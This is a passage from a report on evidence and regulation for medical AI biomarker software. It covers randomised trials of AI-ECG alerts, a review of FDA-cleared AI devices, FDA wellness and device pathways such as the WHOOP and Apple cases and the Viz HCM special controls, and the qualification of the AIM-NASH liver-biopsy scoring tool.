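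Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the effect is real, the alerts prevented about one death per 140 patients, a large benefit for software that reads an existing test. But the confidence interval barely excludes no effect, and many of the researchers could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

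How the alerts saved lives is also unclear. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the other group. Given the size of the high-risk group, this difference accounts for only about 18 of the roughly 56 fewer deaths overall. The score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so a physician who received a warning knew that the patient was in danger but not what was wrong. Another hospital could not easily tell which part of the response to copy, and an independent team should repeat the trial.

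### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the 2025 trial of 13,631 Taiwanese inpatients, had a result similar to EAGLE's. Doctors who received the program's results newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% in the other group. Among patients the program rated high-risk, the figures were 13.0% and 8.9%. About 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram, so the alerts did not lead to more scans overall.

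It is not clear whether the extra diagnoses helped the patients. There were only about 30, and the researchers counted diagnoses for 30 days, a short time for heart failure drugs to work. Both this trial and EAGLE also counted ejection fractions between 40% and 50%, a milder condition for which drugs may do less. A trial that could answer the question would need far more patients and several years. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, points out that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show a benefit to patients' health.

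The largest trial found no increase even in heart failure diagnoses. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 British family practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Doctors in 96 of the practices received stethoscopes that record heart sounds and a 15-second ECG, with software that checks both for three heart conditions. Over 12 months, these practices diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (0.86 to 1.02).

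The doctors rarely used the stethoscope. They made 12,725 recordings, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Imperial College London), Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to an appointment and worked poorly with the electronic records.

Doctors diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the stethoscope as in those they did not. Medcalf presents this as a sign that the device performed well. But doctors chose whom to examine and probably chose patients with symptoms, who would have been diagnosed more often anyway. Only the comparison between randomised practices avoids this problem, and it showed no benefit.

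Two reviews from 2026 reach different conclusions about heart failure detection because only one includes TRICORDER. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE, the Taiwanese inpatient trial and a trial of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria, and found that the programs raised new diagnoses by 36% (interval 12% to 64%). *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) added TRICORDER and found an increase of 22% (interval −30% to 114%).

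Averaging the results of such different trials is not very informative. In EAGLE and the inpatient trial, software analyzed ECGs that doctors had already ordered, whereas in TRICORDER the doctors had to remember to use a new device. In the Nigerian trial, everyone in the program group had an echocardiogram, so the extra scans may explain some of the additional diagnoses. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as high in the text but low in their table, and the low rating is easier to defend.

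Ong and colleagues describe a smaller trial, from 2025, that also measured treatment. It divided 520 Taiwanese patients by cluster between ECG alerts for atrial fibrillation and usual care. The alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses by 40% and the rate of prescriptions for drugs that prevent blood clots by 85%. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause bleeding, and the trial was too small to measure either effect reliably.

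Ong and colleagues found 31 randomised trials of cardiovascular AI. Of these, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only three used death, a new vascular event or recurrence of disease as that outcome. One of the three was the Taiwanese mortality trial. Another tested image-based decision support in 21,603 Chinese stroke patients, and the group treated with it had 26% fewer strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months than the control group.

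### The review of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to function. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

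These figures depend on how the researchers searched. They used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's online summaries, and searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". A summary written at clearance usually does not list a trial that began later. The PubMed search could also miss a paper that used an algorithm's research name instead of its product name. The researchers could not access some summaries and did not systematically look for unregistered studies.

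Other counts suggest that Abulibdeh and colleagues' search missed many trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found prospective data for 53 of 691 devices cleared through 2023, more than they found among twice as many devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found a formal clinical trial in 8.6% of applications. Neither count required a trial to be registered, which may explain part of the difference. The review also overcounted, since its table classifies four of its 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

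Three is probably closer to the truth than 34, because a company whose device had reduced deaths would want to publicize it. But the search establishes only that outcome evidence could be found for three devices, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

### Devices that only measure or sort images

Many of these devices may not need an outcome trial. Radiology accounts for 78% of them, and *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common use of AI across 1,016 authorisations was to measure features of images. If software measures ejection fraction on an ultrasound scan as accurately as a cardiologist, doctors will treat the same patients in the same way, only sooner or at lower cost, so a trial measuring deaths would waste money. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, for example, compared AI drafts of echocardiogram reports with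 human ones and found that they were as good and may halve reading time (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*).

This argument is sound for a device that replaces an existing measurement without changing its meaning. It is weaker for software that sorts scans by urgency, because moving one patient up the queue delays others, and an emergency the software misses may wait longer than before. It fails for software that finds patients whom doctors would not otherwise have tested, such as the ECG programs for low ejection fraction, because the benefit of treating those patients is uncertain.

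Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or by how much they influence decisions, or compare them with devices without AI. Three out of 1,357 is therefore not the share of devices with adequate evidence. A more useful figure would exclude devices that only replace a measurement, but the review does not give enough information to calculate it.

One proposal is for every device to undergo a trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, with outcomes that matter to patients. Many devices don't need such a trial, and 2,000 patients are far too few to study mortality. A trial would need about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, the difference in the Taiwanese mortality trial. Hospitals could make such trials cheaper by running the software on every ECG and sending the alerts for a random half of the patients, as Lin and colleagues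 did.

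## How the United States regulates biomarker software as a medical device

The FDA seldom requires a trial of patient outcomes before a company can sell biomarker software. The evidence it requires depends on what the product is for, so two companies with the same sensor and algorithm can face very different rules.

How the United States regulates a product that uses a blood pressure reading, such as 135/85, depends on the product's intended use. The FDA may decide not to regulate a wristband that shows the reading to people who want to know how well they are recovering from exercise. The law may exempt, as decision support, a program that takes the reading from a patient's record, compares it with a published guideline and suggests treatments to a doctor. But a monitor sold for tracking hypertension (high blood pressure) is a medical device, and the company selling it needs the FDA's permission.

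### Intended use

US law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers the intended use from what a company claims about the product and how it designs and sells it, so a disclaimer that the product is not a medical device does not settle the question. The definition also does not depend on accuracy, so a blood pressure monitor that gives poor readings is still a device, and a step counter may not be one however accurate it is.

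In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's policy on wellness products also covers hardware such as wristbands.

### General wellness products

The FDA's current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. If a product is only for general wellness and is low-risk, the FDA does not intend to check whether it is a medical device, or to enforce the device rules if it is one. Wellness claims can cover fitness, sleep or stress. They can mention a chronic disease only by suggesting that healthy habits may reduce its risk or help people live well with it, and only if the link between the habits and the disease is generally accepted. Products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or carry a hazard such as a laser do not count as low-risk.

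The main addition in 2026 concerns sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen saturation and similar quantities without piercing the skin. They can now qualify as wellness products within these limits:

| A wellness product may | It may not |
|---|---|
| Show blood pressure values, ranges and trends | Refer to hypertension or to the threshold for diagnosing it |
| Relate the values to sleep, stress or recovery | Guide treatment, such as the dose of a drug |
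| Suggest that seeing a health professional may be helpful | Call a reading abnormal, or send continuing alerts for managing a disease |
| Show values like those doctors use, if the maker has validated them | Claim clinical accuracy, or offer itself as a substitute for an authorised device |

One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports "multiple biomarkers", including hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. This use of "biomarker" is looser than the FDA-NIH glossary's, since sleep quality is not a defined characteristic until someone specifies what it consists of. The wristband qualifies as a general wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its values are validated and it makes only wellness claims, because it pierces the skin.

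The policy is weakest on validation. The manufacturer's own testing can be enough, the guidance sets no limit on measurement error, and the FDA does not plan to examine the products. The agency warns that a product's inclusion in the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from a wristband's legal status that its readings are accurate.

### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

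Under the earlier policy, WHOOP, a company that makes fitness bands, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. It gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and the company advertised it as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights". In a warning letter dated 14 July, the FDA told WHOOP that it was selling an unauthorised device (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2025).

WHOOP had argued that the feature was not for diagnosing or treating disease and that the 2016 exemption covered it. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company's stated purpose. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis. WHOOP's display used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range, and some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension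 despite the disclaimers.

The agency also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk. A falsely low reading from the band might reassure someone with hypertension and lead them to delay treatment. High readings at the doctor's office might then seem to be caused by nerves. Untreated hypertension can lead to a stroke, a heart attack or kidney failure, often without earlier symptoms.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP had refused to disable the feature. Five months later the FDA revised its wellness policy. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the revision as a departure from the agency's 2025 position on blood pressure. But Henry Roberts of the FDA said at an industry town hall in February that the policy's basic tenets had not changed. Roberts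 is right that the two general conditions are still wellness use and low risk, but the position on blood pressure did change, as Covington says, since a product can't be both inherently diagnostic and eligible for a policy that excludes diagnosis.

The case ended with a letter from the FDA dated 17 June, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature "as modified", citing the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling. It did not describe the changes, but they were probably necessary, because the new guidance rules out claims such as "medical-grade". They would not have been enough under the 2025 reasoning, which applied to any blood pressure estimate.

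In the letter, the FDA decided not to enforce the rules. It did not find that the feature was accurate, or that the feature had never been a device. It also has not answered its own earlier argument about false reassurance, which applies equally to a wristband sold for wellness. In its new guidance, the FDA still advises companies judging risk to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and the agency does regulate blood pressure monitors.

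### Apple's hypertension notifications

Apple instead asked the FDA to clear its hypertension feature, which the agency did in September 2025. The feature uses the optical sensor in the Apple Watch to record how blood vessels respond to each heartbeat. Software analyses the recordings over 30-day periods and notifies the user if it finds a pattern that suggests hypertension, but it does not display a blood pressure reading.

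The feature is authorised only for people aged 22 or older who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension. It is not intended to diagnose the condition or monitor treatment, and the absence of a notification does not mean that a user's blood pressure is normal.

In a validation study with more than 2,000 participants, Apple's feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. If 200 of 1,000 users had undiagnosed hypertension, the watch would notify 82 of them and miss 118. It would also notify 62 of the 800 users without the condition, so about 57% of the notifications would be correct. About 14% of the 856 users who received no notification would have hypertension.

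A sensitivity of 41% would be poor for a test that a doctor ordered to rule out a disease. It is easier to defend for a watch that people already wear, because the 82 people might otherwise not have learned of their condition for years. Lowering the threshold would detect more people with the condition, but each percentage point of specificity lost would add 10,000 false alarms among a million healthy users.

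WHOOP shows users a blood pressure reading without FDA clearance, while Apple needed clearance for a notification that contains no number. They are regulated differently because of their claims. Apple names a disease, which WHOOP is not allowed to do. Apple's customers can therefore look up how many cases the watch misses, but WHOOP did not have to submit equivalent evidence to the FDA. Seeing a normal-looking number every morning may reassure a user more than the absence of a notification, so the difference in oversight does not correspond well to the difference in risk.

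### Clinical decision support

The 2016 law also exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, a program has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a sensor such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
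4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The ECG programs fail the first condition because they analyse the heart's electrical signal. Apple's feature also analyses a sensor signal, and it is meant for the user instead of a professional. A hospital deterioration score may pass the first three conditions if it uses only entries in the patient's record. The fourth is harder to pass because a doctor can check whether a guideline applies to a patient, but can't follow a calculation with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

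The FDA also revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers still have to explain in plain terms how the software arrives at its recommendations, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*. The law firm adds that how the FDA will apply the two revised policies may stay unclear until the agency takes enforcement action.

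The exemption depends on the doctor being able to notice when the program is wrong about a particular patient. A developer could explain a machine-learning model by listing its inputs, training data and test results. This would help the doctor decide whether to trust the program in general, but it would not help the doctor notice an error about one patient.

### Risk classes, 510(k) and De Novo

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I is for low-risk products such as elastic bandages, class II for moderate-risk ones such as blood pressure cuffs, and class III for high-risk ones such as implanted pacemakers. General controls apply to all three classes and include registering the company, reporting harmful incidents and running a quality system (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA (2026) uses class II when general controls are not enough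 but it knows enough about a type of device to write special controls, which are binding requirements for that type.

Most biomarker software reaches the market through a 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The comparison has several steps:

1. The company chooses a predicate and compares the intended uses. If they differ, the products are not equivalent.
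2. It compares the technology. Differences are acceptable unless they raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
3. If the technology does differ, the company provides data to show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the product for sale.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, however low its risk. The company would then normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. De Novo is an alternative for devices of low or moderate risk. The company can request it after failing to show equivalence in a 510(k), or directly if it already knows there is no predicate. The company describes the device's risks and proposes controls for them, and the FDA decides whether those controls, together with evidence about the device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

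If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type in class I or II, and the first device can serve as a predicate for others. Later makers of equivalent products do not need their own De Novo request, as the FDA (2026) notes in its classification orders, but they must meet the special controls set for the first device. The first company's negotiations with the agency therefore affect its competitors for years.

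### The rules that came from Viz HCM

Viz HCM, the ECG program for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, went through this process. Viz.ai submitted its request on 10 January 2023, and the new classification took effect on 3 August that year. The FDA named the new device type "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". It covers software that uses non-invasive signals from routine care to suggest the likelihood of a single heart or circulatory condition, so that a doctor can arrange further tests. It excludes software for detecting abnormal heart rhythms.

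The FDA published the classification in the Federal Register as order 2026-18612. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the order took effect on 11 September 2026. The order added to the code of regulations a classification that companies had already been using for three years.

The special controls in the FDA's decision on Viz HCM address many of the problems that make published models unreliable, but they leave important choices to the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers:

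| What the special controls require | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Real-world test data from a representative population, independent of the training data | How many patients the test needs |
| At least three geographically diverse test sites that were not used in training | How far apart the sites have to be |
| Results for each site, for relevant demographic groups and for each type of recording equipment | How well the device has to perform in each group |
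| Performance goals that the company justifies by the risks of follow-up tests | The goals themselves |
| Objective measures, with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as examples | Whether the company has to test calibration |
| A study of whether users might misinterpret the output | Which kinds of doctor have to take part |
| A label that states the expected minimum performance and warns against using a negative result to rule out follow-up | How to calculate that minimum |

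The three-site rule is less demanding than it sounds, since Viz.ai met it with hospitals from a single health system in eastern Massachusetts. Its usability study was also limited, with only 16 participants, all of them cardiologists. None made an error, and 15 acknowledged the program's flag. The FDA accepted this because it expected other doctors to be more likely than cardiologists to refer a flagged patient for tests, which is the program's purpose. That is reasonable for positive results, but a family doctor may also be more likely than a cardiologist to assume that a negative result rules out disease. The label warns against this, but a test with family doctors would have been stronger evidence than a warning.

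The special controls do not mention calibration. This would matter if a company wanted to show doctors a percentage instead of a flag, which the phrase "suggest the likelihood" seems to allow. The FDA could still ask for calibration data under the general requirement that a device perform as intended. But a company can't tell from the special controls what calibration data it would need, and a doctor can't assume that the maker of a cleared product has checked the product's probabilities.

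The controls also do not require evidence that patients benefit. In its assessment of Viz HCM's benefits and risks, the FDA identified false negatives as the primary risk and wrote that the program's specificity was high enough to address it. This is a mistake, because only sensitivity indicates how many cases a program misses.

### Later devices under the same regulation

Other companies soon began using the new device type. The FDA cleared the CorVista System five weeks after its Viz HCM decision, according to Innolitics' *QXX · Coronary Artery Disease Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*. Several ECG programs for low ejection fraction followed, and RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II* lists three clearances from 2025. In 2026 the type grew to include cardiac amyloidosis, in which deposits of abnormal protein stiffen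 the heart (Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)*).

| Product | Condition | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| CorVista System | Coronary artery disease | 8 September 2023 |
| Tempus ECG-Low EF | Low ejection fraction | July 2025 |
| Anumana's updated low-ejection-fraction program | Low ejection fraction | 28 July 2025 |
| Apple's hypertension notifications | Hypertension | September 2025 |
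| Bunkerhill ECG-EF | Low ejection fraction | 19 September 2025 |
| Anumana's amyloidosis program | Cardiac amyloidosis | 7 April 2026 |
| EchoNext | Structural heart disease | 8 June 2026 |
| Tempus ECG-PH | Pulmonary hypertension | 21 August 2026 |

The FDA's *Product Classification* database also has a category under this regulation for software that flags aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

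The regulation covers software that identifies a single condition, but EchoNext's developers trained it to detect several kinds of structural heart disease. RegDataLab's *510(k) K260332* records that the FDA cleared it under the same product code as Viz HCM. The agency presumably accepted "structural heart disease" as one condition. That is defensible if every positive result leads to the same follow-up test, an echocardiogram, but it makes the regulation's scope depend on how a company names its target.

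### The draft guidance on AI devices

Each set of special controls applies to one type of device. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for any device that uses AI. It recommends what to include in a submission and covers the product's whole life, from design to use in hospitals.

Under the draft, companies should explain what the model does, who will use it, and where its output fits into the user's work. They should describe how they collected the training and test data, who determined the right answers, and how they kept the two sets separate. They should also report performance, with confidence intervals, overall and in important subgroups. If a doctor makes the final decision, the company may also need to test how well doctors perform with the software, since a good model can still mislead people who misunderstand it.

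In the draft, the FDA also advises companies to consider how later changes in patients or equipment could affect the model, and to describe any plan for monitoring its performance after sale. It also suggests a "model card", a short summary for users of the model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. A hospital could use one to check, for example, whether anyone had tested a program on its make of ECG machine.

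Much of this overlaps with the Viz HCM controls, but special controls are binding, while guidance is only a recommendation, even once it is final. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

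### Whether equivalence suits algorithms

The 510(k) route works best when reviewers can compare how two products work. They can do this with two blood pressure cuffs, which both squeeze the arm and detect the pulse. But two neural networks can look for the same disease in the same ECG and rely on different features of the tracing, so good results from the first are not evidence that the second works. Critics also worry about long chains of predicates. If each product in a chain had a sensitivity two percentage points below its predicate's, and reviewers accepted each difference as small, the sixth product's sensitivity would be ten points below the first's.

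Such chains can be long, and many later clearances can depend on a single early decision. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, relays a claim by the software company Monebo that 51 later clearances trace their predicates back to its ECG products. This does not show that any of the 51 is worse than the original.

Defenders of the 510(k) can point out that the special controls provide most of the assurance that a device is safe and effective. A company that names Viz HCM as its predicate has to follow the same special controls, which require it to test its own software at three or more new sites and report its own subgroup results. It can't rely on Viz.ai's results. The route is also faster. EchoNext's review took about four months, compared with nearly seven for Viz HCM. Requiring a separate De Novo for every condition could also leave similar programs under different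 rules.

For heart notification software, the defenders have the better argument about evidence, but the critics have the stronger case about how broadly a device type can apply. Viz HCM is a prescription product that analyses hospital ECGs for a rare disease and sends its results to doctors. Apple's feature analyses an optical signal from a consumer watch for a very common condition and notifies the wearer directly. False alarms and missed cases have different consequences in these two settings, so performance goals that suit one need to be justified again for the other. A published minimum sensitivity for each condition would also prevent sensitivity from gradually declining from one predicate to the next.

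Some in the industry want less review. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) asked for comments on a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids*, a company would need an earlier 510(k) clearance, a plan to monitor products after sale, and measures for transparency and training. The special controls would still apply.

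The petition's argument is that a company that has passed one review knows how to do the tests. That may be true, but a company's first model is no better evidence of how well its second works than a competitor's model would be. Under such an exemption, the FDA would also learn of a poorly designed test only after hospitals had started using the product. The petition does not cover heart notification software, though the same argument could easily be made for it.

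### Whether clearance validates a biomarker

A company with a cleared product can fairly claim that its evidence has been scrutinized more closely than most published research. Most published models have not been externally validated, whereas every program cleared under the Viz HCM regulation must be tested at sites not used in its training. FDA reviewers can also ask for analyses that a journal's referees would never see.

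But clearance supports only the claim in the indications for use. Tempus ECG-PH, for example, targets a true biomarker, the average pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The software indicates whether an ECG has signs of a pressure above 20 mmHg. Hodson reports that its output is only a yes or a no, and that doctors should not use it to monitor a patient over time. The clearance therefore supports using the software to choose patients for further tests, but not treating its result as a pressure measurement.

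Under the regulation, software of this type is not intended to give "diagnostic quality output". An FDA clearance under it is therefore not proof of a validated diagnostic biomarker.

Clearance means more when the authorised output is a measurement. In June, the FDA (2026) published an order for a class II type of machine-learning software that takes quantitative measurements from medical images. Reviewers of such a product mainly assess whether its measurements are accurate, which is also part of what a biomarker needs. But an accurate measurement of a heart chamber might still be a poor guide to who will benefit from a drug. Doctors and researchers can better judge whether to rely on a cleared product from its indications for use and test results than from the word "cleared" in an advertisement.

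### Models built by hospitals

Many hospitals build models for use on their own patients and do not sell them. The legal definition of a device depends on a product's intended use, not on who made it, so it does not clearly distinguish these models from commercial ones that do the same job.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

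There are good reasons to treat these models differently. A hospital can test a model on the same kind of patients it will treat, using its own machines and records. It can also see the outcomes and correct the model when its performance declines. A full FDA submission for every revision would be expensive for a tool that brings in no sales, and some hospitals would keep an outdated model or go without one.

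The first argument for applying ordinary device rules to a hospital's own model is that a missed diagnosis harms the patient just as much as one from a commercial product. Without those rules, the hospital would also be judging its own work, possibly against its own billing codes. Companies could reasonably object if hospitals could use a model after less testing than companies must do for a similar one.

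A separate framework would be justified if it replaced FDA review and caught errors equally well. The hospital could first run the model without showing doctors its results, and have people who did not build the model check the diagnoses. It could then publish the model's performance and repeat the test at fixed intervals. Large academic centres have the staff for this, but small hospitals may not, which is a reason to limit the framework to institutions that can show they do the work.

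Regulation is hardest to define when a model leaves the hospital that built it. EchoNext began in a hospital system and reached the FDA as the product of a company, Pathwai. If a medical centre gives its model to a hospital in another state for free, it has not sold the model, but the main argument for lighter rules no longer holds because the new hospital has different patients and equipment. Rules based on who uses a model, and on whose patients, would handle this better than rules based on whether anyone pays for it.

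## Qualifying a digital biomarker for drug trials

Even if biomarker software is cleared as a device, a drug company may not be able to use its output as evidence that a drug works. Drug regulators can also accept a tool that has no clearance. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images*, drug regulators in the United States and the European Union have backed AIM-NASH, a program that scores liver biopsies, although it had no FDA clearance as a diagnostic outside trials at the time.

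Device and drug regulators ask different questions partly because errors have different effects in clinics and in trials. In a clinic, a wrong result affects one patient, and a doctor can often catch it with a second test. In a trial, random errors partly cancel out across hundreds of patients, but a small error that affects the treated group more than the comparison group can be mistaken for a drug effect.

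### One application or any programme

A company can ask a regulator to accept a measure for one drug by submitting the evidence for the measure along with its trial plans. The decision applies only to that drug, so another company that wants to use the same measure has to make its own case.

When a regulator qualifies a measure, any company may rely on it within a stated context of use. PathAI (2025), which makes AIM-NASH, explains that drug developers can use a qualified tool in their FDA applications without resubmitting its evidence or having it reviewed again. The regulator still judges the rest of the trial, including whether the drug's effect is large enough to matter. In a 2022 presentation on the FDA's programme, Bandukwala lists scientific consensus as another way for a biomarker to become established.

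Seeking acceptance of a measure for a single drug makes sense when one company needs the measure soon. Qualification suits a measure that many companies need, because it saves each of them from repeating the same work.

### The FDA's three stages and the EMA's opinion

A law passed in 2016 set out three submissions for FDA qualification, and the agency accepts or declines each one:

1. In the letter of intent, the developer describes the need for the biomarker and proposes a context of use. The FDA publishes a summary of the letter.
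2. In the qualification plan, the developer describes how it has validated the measurement, summarises the existing data, and explains how it will fill the gaps.
3. The full qualification package contains the completed studies and analyses.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers developers advice while they plan their studies and a qualification opinion once the studies are complete. A working party drafts the opinion, the public can comment, and the agency's committee for human medicines adopts the final version. A positive opinion means the committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later drug applications, according to the agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

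Qualification is slow at both the FDA and the EMA. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* shows that the company sent the FDA its letter of intent for AIM-NASH in April 2020 and a draft plan that December, and was still revising the plan in March 2023. The FDA qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, more than five and a half years after the letter. The EMA process took about four years and four months from the first draft document to the opinion in February 2025. PathAI spent some of that time on its own studies.

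The last stage of qualification alone, in which the FDA reviews the full package, can take almost two years. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) covers glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood that can reveal liver damage. The agency received the full package on 2 December 2023 and qualified the biomarker on 12 November 2025.

Two successful cases are too few to show how long qualification usually takes or how often it succeeds. But successes are still rare for digital and AI tools, since the EMA qualified its first digital primary endpoint in 2023 and both agencies qualified their first AI tool in 2025.

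### How AIM-NASH scores a biopsy

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. To test a drug for it, researchers usually biopsy the liver before and after treatment, and pathologists score both samples under a microscope. They give 0 to 3 points for fat, 0 to 3 for inflammation and 0 to 2 for ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells). They also grade scarring, or fibrosis, from stage 0 to stage 4 (cirrhosis).

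Experts often disagree on these scores, so trials commonly use a panel of three. AIM-NASH is meant to let one pathologist replace the panel. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how it works. Convolutional neural networks first label each pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat or scar tissue. PathAI trained them on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second set of networks, trained on scores from ten pathologists, converts the pattern of labels into scores. Some of the ten were habitually stricter than others. During training, the networks estimated each pathologist's bias separately, and the finished program scores slides without those biases.

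A pathologist can display AIM-NASH's pixel labels as a coloured overlay and see which tissue the program labelled as scar. This is an advantage over ECG programs that go directly from signal to diagnosis. AIM-NASH's scores also refer to named features of the liver, so they can serve as a biomarker.

### The context of use

PathAI originally proposed calling AIM-NASH itself a monitoring biomarker. The version that the EMA agreed keeps the tool and the biomarker apart:

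| Part of the context of use | What the EMA agreed |
|---|---|
| Function | A tool that determines "a disease activity biomarker" from the scores for fat, inflammation and ballooning and the fibrosis stage |
| User | A single central pathologist, whom the tool assists |
| Setting | Phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH |
| Purpose | Choosing patients for the trial, and evaluating primary or secondary outcomes that are based on biopsies |
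| Pathologist's duty | To confirm that the sample can be scored, look for any additional findings, and accept or reject each of the four scores |
| Equipment | Slides scanned with one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2 |

According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's context of use covers the same phases and both purposes, and its outcomes are those for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect measure while it gathers proof that patients benefit.

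In the workflow that the EMA reviewed, pathologists have less freedom than the FDA (2025) suggests when it describes them as "fully responsible for final interpretation". A pathologist who differs from the program by one point on a feature still accepts the program's score. If the difference is two points or more, the pathologist rejects the score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. Pathologists can also reject a slide because of poor quality or signs of another disease.

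In the main validation study, pathologists differed from the program by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. A one-point difference can matter because many MASH trials count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success.

### The comparison studies

The main study used 1,501 biopsy samples from three earlier drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Their result was the reference standard. Eight other pathologists then scored samples by eye, with at least three assigned to each sample, and six more scored them using AIM-NASH.

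PathAI measured agreement with the reference using weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The company had to show that using AIM-NASH did not lower kappa by 0.1 or more.

| Feature | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Kappa by eye | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
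| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

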